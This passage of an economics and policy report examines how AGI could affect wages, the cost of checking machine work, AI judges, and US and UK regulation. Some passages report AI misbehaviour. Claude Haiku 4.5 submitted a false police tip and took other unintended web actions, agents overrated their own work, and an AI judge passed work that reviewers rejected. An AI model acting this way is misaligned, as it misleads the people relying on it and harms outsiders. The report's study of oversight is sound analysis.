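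Restrepo treats the abrupt and smooth cases as two extremes and thinks the real path could combine them. Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the abrupt case, since AI's abilities are advancing in leaps and people whose work it can't do are earning more. Construction workers on data centres make about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other projects, according to the hiring platform Skillit. But that premium could just as well be a sign of the smooth case, because companies pay it to get more compute.

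### How fast automation can go before wages collapse

Korinek and Suh use a similar model but emphasise the path to full automation. Tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do increasingly complex ones as technology advances. Automating a task raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer remaining tasks. More capital helps workers because it makes the work that only they can do scarcer relative to capital. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how fast capital accumulates compared with the pace of automation.

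Wages can collapse before automation is complete. In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital for every worker and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. When machines can do ten-elevenths of tasks (about 91%), each remaining task has as many workers as each automated task has machines. Workers are then no longer scarce relative to machines, and it becomes profitable to put some of them back on tasks that machines can also do.

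That example holds the amount of capital fixed. In the four main scenarios, people save and invest.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never complete | They rise with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
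| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fast at first, with a long tail of harder tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy grows by 18% a year in the long run after full automation, but wages do not recover in either AGI scenario. Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, which falls to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. But 0.5 is also the wage in their model before any automation, so the fall is compatible with Restrepo's theorem. The two papers sound different mainly because Restrepo compares full automation with a world without compute, while Korinek and Suh start from an economy where machines already do about 60% of tasks.

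They also calculate how the speed of automation affects wages, assuming machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, forever. In this model, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until the rate reaches 9% a year. Beyond that, wages grow more slowly because capital can't accumulate fast enough, and above 18% a year they collapse. The exact numbers depend on values chosen for illustration, such as how much people save, but the results show how the same technology can be good or bad for workers depending on its speed.

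A government could slow automation to protect wages. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would start slowing automation in year 14. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would produce only a small fraction of what it could have.

Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. If minerals or some other fixed input accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after about 25. Capital eventually stops growing because people can't create more minerals as they build more machines, but automation continues.

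### Will compute keep growing and keep its price?

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but Thompson and colleagues object that somebody has to pay for it. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. If both kinds of progress run out, more computing power will cost proportionally more money, and compute might stop growing long before there is enough to automate everything.

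In the food and energy example, if compute stopped growing at 4,000 units, workers would keep 20% of income rather than none. Thompson and colleagues consider a long delay realistic. They cite an analysis of computer vision in which people remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Later estimates by Li and colleagues suggest that such a delay is much less likely if firms share systems.

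They are less worried about work that customers want a human to do, such as professional sport. The economy can grow without more athletes, so most of Restrepo's results hold even if AGI can do only the work that growth requires. They have stronger doubts that constant returns to scale apply to what people want. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment, and they may have enough of some other goods.

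*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) considers the possibility that there will be more compute than valuable problems for it to work on. If there are more problems than compute can handle, compute has a price and people earn something by saving it, as in Restrepo's model. If there are fewer, some compute sits idle and its price falls to zero. People who know less than the AI then lose their jobs, provided the AI can work without a human. Income goes to the owners of the problems, such as a company with a long list of clients.

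Firms can create more problems for AI by turning vague needs into well-defined tasks. They have to specify the job, supply the data and verify the result. If AI solves 80% of problems and each solution is worth $100, an attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing a problem costs $30, firms will keep preparing more until compute is scarce, and the compute for each attempt will sell for $50. If preparing a problem costs $90, firms won't prepare any, and the price of compute will be zero once there is more of it than the existing problems can use.

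Garicano also considers a case in which compute is free but every problem still needs a person, perhaps because somebody must be accountable. Human time is then the only scarce input, so all income goes to workers. At the same price of AI, the labour share in his model can be anything from almost nothing to 100%. Restrepo assumes that more compute can always produce proportionally more of what people value, so the price of compute in his limit can't reach zero.

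### Weak links

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about growth to "weak links", meaning work that holds everything else back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates this with a desktop computer. It has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive, because she still has to decide what to calculate.

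Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have tried to put numbers on this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, suppose that machines do some tasks infinitely well while all other work stays the same. Output then rises by this factor:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP currently spent on the tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited amounts of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of others.

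They assume that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP and set σ to 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work then raises GDP by only about 19% (the paper prints 18%). If σ is 0.5, GDP rises by 50%, and if σ is 0.75, it more than triples. So even if the capability claim is entirely true, the economy might grow only modestly as long as physical work remains a weak link. But the calculation leaves the replaced office workers idle. If they moved into the remaining work, the gain would be larger, although they would compete with the people already doing it.

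The long-run split of income between workers and capital depends on whether machines can do the last few percent of tasks. Capital's share rises to 100% if machines eventually do everything, as in Restrepo's model, but falls to zero if people must always do 5% of tasks, because machines become so abundant that nearly all of the value lies in what only people can do. In that case, infinite productivity in the other 95% of tasks multiplies output by about 3.6, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at their 5%. Restrepo avoids this outcome by assuming that computers can do all bottleneck work and that any work left to people is supplementary. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, so a single task that machines can't do holds back growth.

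They also simulate how quickly these changes might happen, with machines improving ideas as well as goods. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. The simulations with full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. It may therefore be hard to tell in advance from economic statistics whether labour will end up with all of the income or none.

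If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper is preliminary, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% growth in 2040 for the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because automation could happen earlier than Jones assumes.

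Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence is weaker than the precision of these figures suggests. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". Halving the estimated rate of automation cuts the measured advantage of machines over people in American business overall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Neither simulation uses data on how fast AI itself is improving. The evidence for weak links therefore supports expecting a delay more than it supports any particular date.

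### Acemoglu's small estimate

Daron Acemoglu's forecast is lower still. According to Jones and Tonetti, he estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, his estimate implies a productivity gain of at most 1%, and theirs a gain of about 7%.

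Estimates like Acemoglu's multiply the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the share of those costs it saves. If AI affects 5% of costs within ten years and saves 15% of them, productivity rises by 0.75% in total. If it affects 40% and saves half, the same calculation gives 20%, or nearly 2% a year. The method is only approximate for large changes, but it shows that the first result is small because its inputs are small. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) similarly attributes the range of forecasts to different assumptions about how many tasks AI covers, how quickly firms adopt it and reorganise, and whether it speeds up innovation.

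Acemoglu's estimate is compatible with Restrepo's theory because it covers a decade in which AI does a small part of the work, but it conflicts with Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario. AI's abilities have grown so much since 2024 that it could probably affect a much larger share of tasks than Acemoglu assumed. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits has stayed at 37%, which fits his estimate better than it fits an economy about to automate everything.

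## Whether people can check what machines produce

In Restrepo's model, work from a computer is worth as much as the same work from a person. A firm can count on that only if someone can tell whether the computer got it right. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu model an economy with this problem. They argue that machine work can grow as fast as companies add compute, whereas checking depends on experienced people, who take years to train and have limited time. Restrepo concludes that people won't be missed, but Catalini, Hui and Wu think they will be, because someone has to decide what the machines should do, check the results and take responsibility for them.

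### The cost of checking

Every task in the model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is:

cost to automate = complexity / (compute × knowledge)

A task is more complex when someone would have to measure more things to know whether it had gone well, so business strategy is more complex than data entry. Knowledge includes what anyone can read and what a company keeps to itself, such as records of unusual cases. Doubling the compute halves the cost, and a firm prefers the machine once this cost falls below the wage.

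The cost to verify is what a competent person's check costs:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work was sound, not the time a checker spends reading it. It is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues include the delay because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

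Suppose a checker's wage is 100, the delay is 3 and the checker's experience is 2. Checking then costs 100 × 3 / 2 = 150. If the task justifies spending at most 120 on checking, nobody will pay for it. A checker with experience of 3 lowers the cost to 100, which is within the limit. But experienced checkers are scarce, and if competition raises their wage to 130, checking costs 130, which is over the limit again.

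At 130, she still costs less than her less experienced colleague at 150. Catalini and colleagues also consider a case in which pay rises faster than experience, making the best checkers the most expensive to use. In this example, that would happen if her wage exceeded 150. They expect the top experts to work mainly where mistakes are costly for whoever makes them, as in health care, finance and defence, while other industries do without them.

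The formula probably overestimates the cost of slow feedback, because it triples the cost when the delay triples. An engineer who approves a bridge is responsible for it for decades, but she approves many other bridges in the meantime. If there is a 1% chance of a loss of 5,000, covering that risk costs about 50 whether the loss would appear after one year or three.

Slow feedback is also dangerous because mistakes pile up before anyone notices the first one. If a system writes 150 reports a day and a flaw takes 90 days to surface, it will have written 13,500 reports by then, perhaps all with the same flaw. Catalini and colleagues cite the property company Zillow, whose pricing algorithm systematically overvalued homes in 2021. Zillow had bought many of them before it found out what they would sell for.

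### Four zones of work

Comparing the two costs with what a firm is willing to pay divides work into four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Transcribing a clear recording belongs in the safe industrial zone, since anyone can check the transcript against the audio. The engagement ring from the Remote Labor Index was in the human artisan zone in July, because the AI's version wasn't good enough and a jeweller could see that at a glance. A ten-year company strategy may be in the runaway risk zone, because an AI system can write one in minutes but it will take years to tell whether it is good. Deciding which unknown inventor to back may belong in the pure tacit zone, where work is expensive both to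 automate and to check.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share whose results people can afford to check. If machines can do 80% of tasks cheaply and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. With enough compute, machines can do every task cheaply, and the gap widens to 50 points unless people can afford to check more.

This number can be misleading because it is a difference between two totals. Suppose machines can cheaply do 50 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to check 50, but only 20 tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet 30 of the 50 tasks that machines do cheaply are in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the risk comes from the unchecked tasks, not the net gap.

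Supporters of the theory that people adopt AI sooner for tasks whose results are easy to check point to chatbots and image generators, which caught on early and produce results users can judge in seconds. These examples fit the theory, but the products were also cheap and easy to try, so their popularity is weak evidence that easy checking speeds adoption. A better test would compare adoption across tasks that AI does equally well but that differ in how easily people can check the results.

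### Why a firm might skip the checks

Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm will often replace people with a machine even when it can't afford to check the machine's work, because the firm collects all of the savings and bears only part of the damage.

Suppose a person does a task for 200 and makes no mistakes. A machine does it for 10, but one result in 20 is wrong and causes damage of 4,000, an average of 200 per task. A check costs 100 and catches every mistake. The machine then costs 110 per task with checks and 210 without, compared with 200 for the person. If the firm has to pay for all the damage, it will use the machine and check the work.

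Now suppose customers and strangers bear three-quarters of the damage. Without checks, the firm pays 10 for the machine and an average of 50 for its share of the damage, or 60 altogether. It will skip the checks even though they would save more in total than they cost. In this example, the firm has a reason to check only if it bears more than half of the damage.

Catalini and colleagues call this externality (a cost that falls on outsiders) a "Trojan Horse" because the bad output looks good when it arrives. Their examples include software that passes all its tests but contains a hidden weakness, and a tutoring program that raises students' satisfaction by giving them the answers. They also think firms will invest too little in better methods of checking, because competitors benefit from those too.

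AI output sometimes goes unchecked without anyone deciding to skip the checks. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's account of "secret cyborgs", employees who do much of their work with AI and don't tell their managers. A manager who believes an experienced analyst wrote a forecast will read it less sceptically than she would if she knew it came from AI.

Skipping checks is also often sensible. If the mistakes in the example caused damage of 400 instead of 4,000, they would cost 20 per task on average, and spending 100 to prevent them would be a waste. The model hardly allows for this because only verified machine work adds to output. Suppose machines do 100 units of work, people can check 40 of them, and 90% of the work does what people intended. The 40 checked units count as output. Of the other 60, 6 count as harmful and 54 as neither useful nor harmful, though a correct translation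 is useful even if nobody has checked it.

Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply but much of it is worthless. Their model makes that outcome look closer than it is, because it assigns no value to good work that no one has checked.

### Fewer juniors, fewer checkers

The supply of checkers depends on how many people have learned the work by doing it. In the simple version of the model, experience builds up through routine work and deliberate practice, and fades over time:

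yearly change in experience = routine work + practice − d × experience

Here d is the share of experience that a profession loses each year as people retire, forget or fall behind. If people spend 0.3 of their time on routine work, do no separate practice and lose 10% of their experience a year (d = 0.1), experience settles at 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. In the checking example, that is enough to keep the cost at 100.

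If AI takes over a third of the routine work, the steady level of experience drops to 2, and the cost of a check eventually rises to 150. Because experienced people leave gradually, the cost doesn't pass the budget of 120 until about seven years after the change, when experience has fallen to 2.5. A firm that stopped training juniors could therefore save money for years before it noticed a shortage of people who could check the work. As in Zhang's account of training, it might also hope to hire them from other firms.

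The shortfall in young people's employment in exposed occupations is consistent with the first step in this process. It is much too early for data on the later steps. The closest evidence Catalini and colleagues offer is Matthew Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which trainee surgeons had to find unofficial ways to learn skills they no longer picked up in ordinary training.

One remedy is practice outside production. In the example, people who spent a tenth of their time on realistic simulations would keep their experience at 3, if an hour of simulation taught as much as an hour of work. MIT Sloan's press release about the model, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), suggests that AI could compress years of experience into months, but it doesn't mention any trial in which this happened. Airlines have long used simulators to prepare pilots for engine failures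 that most of them will never face, so the general idea is sound. But Catalini and colleagues add that a machine can learn any task that people can simulate perfectly, so simulators are best at teaching the cases for which people will be needed least.

The equation also leaves out anything people learn from checking. A junior who reviews AI drafts all day and sees what a senior colleague changes may learn a lot. If she learned as much this way as by writing the drafts herself, moving her from writing to reviewing wouldn't reduce her experience. The model's prediction of a shortage therefore depends on how much people learn from reviewing, which researchers can measure.

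Experts face a different problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". When a lawyer corrects a contract that AI drafted, her correction can become training data for the next model. She can't prevent this by refusing the work, because another lawyer will take it. This seriously threatens her pay but less clearly threatens oversight, because nobody has to catch the mistake if the next model no longer makes it.

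### How much follows from the definitions

Catalini and colleagues limit human oversight to what nobody can yet measure. Once a check becomes measurable, they count it as machine work. Software tests are their example. A programmer who used to try out every button now runs a program that does so, and her checking now counts as "execution".

By definition, therefore, machines can't take over human oversight. If housework meant only the chores that no appliance can do, appliances couldn't do housework either, but that wouldn't tell anyone how many hours of chores were left. The important questions are how much checking remains after machines have taken over everything they can and whether people can keep up with it, and the definitions don't answer them.

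The widening gap depends on the assumption that more compute lowers the cost of automating tasks but not the cost of checking them. When Catalini and colleagues relax this assumption and let firms use AI as the checker, the cost of checking also falls toward zero as compute grows, and the gap closes in their model. They respond that these checks would be unreliable, because an AI checker with similar training will tend to miss the same mistakes. They represent this as a large penalty on AI checking, but they assume its size rather than estimate it.

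A second checker helps less when it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose a system produces 1,000 faulty documents, and each of two checkers misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, 40 faulty documents get past both. If they miss the same ones, 200 do, as many as with one checker. So the pessimistic conclusion depends heavily on how closely the errors of AI workers and AI checkers match.

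### AI judges

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge is an AI agent that opens an AI system's work and a freelancer's in the appropriate programs, then decides whether a client would accept the system's version. The Center set the judge's strictness so that it passed about 3% of the work from four earlier systems, as human reviewers had, and then tried it on two new models.

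| Model | Human reviewers passed | AI judge passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, but human reviewers passed only 15. A client who relied on the judge would therefore have accepted at least 28 projects that the reviewers found unacceptable, about two-thirds of those the judge passed. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the 45 projects the judge passed were unacceptable to the reviewers.

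The Center's explanation supports the worry about shared weaknesses. To evaluate a 3D model, the judge has to open it in design software and view it from several sides. Operating such software is one of the things AI agents do worst. A judge that can't use it well will see the attractive picture of GPT-5.5's bathroom but miss that the underlying model is malformed.

The judge still ranked the models almost exactly as people did, so it could show which of two systems was better even though it badly overstated how good both were. A stricter threshold would correct the average pass rate, but the judge might still pass the wrong projects. On the office tasks in GDPval, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts only about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. AI judges therefore seem to match people's judgments much more closely when the work is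 mostly text.

An AI checker can also be useful for finding faults even when its approval is a poor reason to accept the work. The Center found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and that a separate AI critic improved it. If a critic reports that a file is missing, anyone can confirm this in seconds, but if it reports no problems, the client still doesn't know whether there are any.

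Catalini and colleagues likewise favour tools that help people check work, rather than AI that replaces them. For instance, a tool might link every figure in a report to the document it came from. If that cut the reviewer's time from an hour to 15 minutes, the hundred copies of the report-writing system in the opening example would need about 470 reviewers instead of nearly 1,900. But a fourfold increase in output would bring the number back to nearly 1,900.

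### Work that is easy to check

The best general reply to the model is that checking work is often much easier than producing it. For example, it can be extremely hard to find the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number, but it is easy to check the answer by multiplying them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* accepts the point and gives protein structures and mathematical proofs as examples of "easy verification". But its examples of "shaky verification" include thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could establish its side effects.

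Office work varies in how easily people can check it. A clerk can check that an invoice matches an order much faster than she could track down a missing payment. Omissions are harder to check for, because a lawyer has to read a 300-page contract to be sure that a two-page summary leaves out nothing important. That reading is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof that a person or an AI system has written in the programming language Lean. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, on October 18, 2026, and that a Lean version of the proof existed the next day.

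Length is no longer much of an obstacle to checking a proof. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, runs to about 15,000 pages. Reading it at 20 pages every working day would take about three years. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The agents produced more than people could check, but their work also helped check the human proof by exposing errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

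People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts its customer list and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this requirement, because the company didn't also require every customer to appear in the output. The proof checker can't detect the omission, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement. But reading a statement and its definitions carefully is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

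This success is hard to extend to most paid work. A sales manager, for example, can't formally define what makes a quote fair to a long-standing customer. But parts of many jobs do have precise rules, so programs can check, for example, whether accounts balance or a building plan leaves enough room for a fire exit. Each automated check leaves people less to check, even though Catalini and colleagues no longer count a check as oversight once a program does it.

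### Checking a sample

People can also check a sample of the output rather than all of it. The hundred copies in the opening example write 15,000 reports a day. A firm could pick 300 at random, and 38 reviewers could check them in a day. If they found no serious errors, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the day's reports contained one. A sample of 300 would be just as informative if the system wrote 15 million reports, so a firm doesn't need more reviewers to estimate the error rate as output grows.

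But up to 150 of the 15,000 reports could still be bad, and the sample would not show which. This may be tolerable for restaurant reviews but not for prescriptions. Sampling is also poor at catching rare disasters. If one report in 10,000 contains a disastrous error, the machines produce one or two a day, and a daily sample of 300 will catch one on only about 3% of days. Sampling works better for mistakes that are small and independent of one another, since it gives a firm nearly all the information it needs at a fraction of the cost of checking every report. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to rely on sampling, but they understate its value for such mistakes by treating it as a form of rationing.

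Some problems show up only when somebody looks at many pieces of work together. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) in which people working with AI produced 50% more per person and the text was better, but the results were much more alike. A reviewer who judged the texts one by one could approve them all without noticing the similarity.

### People who trust the machine too much

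The formula for the cost to verify assumes that a person who checks a result finds out whether it is right. Experiments suggest that people often accept the machine's result instead.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group on business problems, with some allowed to use GPT-4. GPT-4 helped on most tasks, but the researchers also included a problem on which they expected it to give a plausible but wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved that problem, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. Most of the consultants could have found the right answer themselves, but many of those with AI accepted the wrong one.

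Experience seems to help people catch a machine's mistakes, as the model implies, but even experienced people can miss most of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, all groups were right about 80% of the time. When they were incorrect, the least experienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

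Both experiments are from 2023. Newer AI makes fewer mistakes on problems like these, but that doesn't necessarily make people better at catching the mistakes that remain. If one result in 20 is wrong, someone who checks eight results a day will find a mistake every two or three days. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she will find one about every six months, and by then she is very unlikely to read the last result of the day as carefully as the first.

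Each mistake also costs more to find as mistakes become rarer. At 100 per check, finding a mistake costs 2,000 on average when one result in 20 is wrong and 100,000 when one in 1,000 is. If a mistake does 4,000 of damage, checking every result is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. Firms will therefore have good reason to check less as AI improves, which leaves them exposed if the few remaining mistakes are unusually harmful.

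Catalini and colleagues also cite a 2020 model by Athey and co-authors in which employees put less effort into gathering information when an AI system usually makes the decision. A firm may then do better by leaving the decision to the employee, even if the AI predicts more accurately. The firm may also have a reason not to make its AI more reliable, because employees would stop paying attention.

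### Oversight inside AI companies

AI companies have the most capable systems and the staff who understand them best, so they are a good place to see whether people are slowing AI down. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

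Human work could become a bottleneck as AI gets faster. Suppose a code change used to take ten hours, six for writing the code and four for deciding what to change and reviewing the result. If AI writes the code instantly, the change still takes four hours, so better AI code writing can make the work at most two and a half times as fast.

But the 88% includes changes to which a person contributed code, and an engineer can steer a change with one sentence and barely look at the result, so the figure doesn't measure checking. Research can also be slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. Google's accounts also differ somewhat. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building its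 successors was a major factor in recent progress. Both statements could be true if AI's help has kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Google also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and to try to impress people in an interview.

An incident at Anthropic shows a failure of oversight that the formula does not cover. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting this took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam.

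In the model, people learn of a mistake late because the truth takes time to emerge, or they don't look because looking takes too much effort. Neither explanation fits well here. Anyone at Anthropic who had read the tip when the AI model sent it could presumably have seen that something was wrong, and reading one message takes almost no effort. The hard part is knowing which message to read among the enormous number of things AI systems do every day. A single incident can't show how often this happens, but it shows that even an easy check doesn't help if nobody knows to make it.

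Anthropic found other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and called their impact minimal. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that the company responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This leaves people with less to check, because a system that can't reach a website can't send it anything, but it also limits what the system can do.

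## Whether full deployment will be permitted

Anthropic chose to cut off its models' internet access. Governments, courts, professions, unions and customers can restrict AI too, and the permission claim assumes that they won't restrict it enough to keep people in most cognitive jobs. A government can block the release of a model. A law or a union contract can keep a released model out of a particular job. Courts can make employers or developers pay for a model's mistakes, which makes replacing people less profitable. The public can vote for stricter rules or refuse to buy the service.

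### Releasing a model

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a leading AI model off the market almost overnight. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new AI models.

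Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Its letter required a licence before any foreign person could access them, even an Anthropic employee working in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave users access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

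On June 26 the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The legal basis for the letter was uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter, and an article on the legal site Just Security had argued that courts would immediately block a permit system without plausible backing in a statute. But Anthropic withdrew the models before any court could rule, so these doubts did not prevent the shutdown.

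OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in early July. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare. He argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that although no single step amounts to licensing, a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products can hardly treat the next request as optional. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and declined to publish it. Conner worries that a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a rival's.

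"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened in June and July, but OpenAI complied, so nobody has tested how far the licensing goes. It also had little to do with jobs. The order covers models based on their hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could do every accountant's work but was poor at hacking.

Models that anyone can download are another gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework takes a hands-off approach to these open models, which include leading Chinese ones. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but if thousands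 of offices had downloaded copies, the department could not have recalled them.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress could give the government clear authority over releases but has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

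*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
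| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before every release | Government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes them |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills and is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its regulator could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. If time horizons kept doubling every four months or so, as METR measured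 for recent models, they would grow more than twentyfold in those 18 months.

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control the next one, which improves the chances of new versions, but Trump could still veto them. None of the three bills would limit how many workers an employer may replace with a model that has passed its tests.

None of the current federal bills overrides stronger state laws, so states would remain free to restrict AI in particular occupations. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for the most advanced models, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Even that version mostly left states to regulate how people use AI.

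### Limits on how capable AI may become

AI companies and foreign governments have proposed limits on the technology itself. On September 29, leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

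The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement on AI. In a November 30 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said that humans must always keep control of AI and warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under its four principles, AI should do what people want and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts should check how developers manage the risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The compact is so far only a proposal, and G20 agreements are not legally binding.

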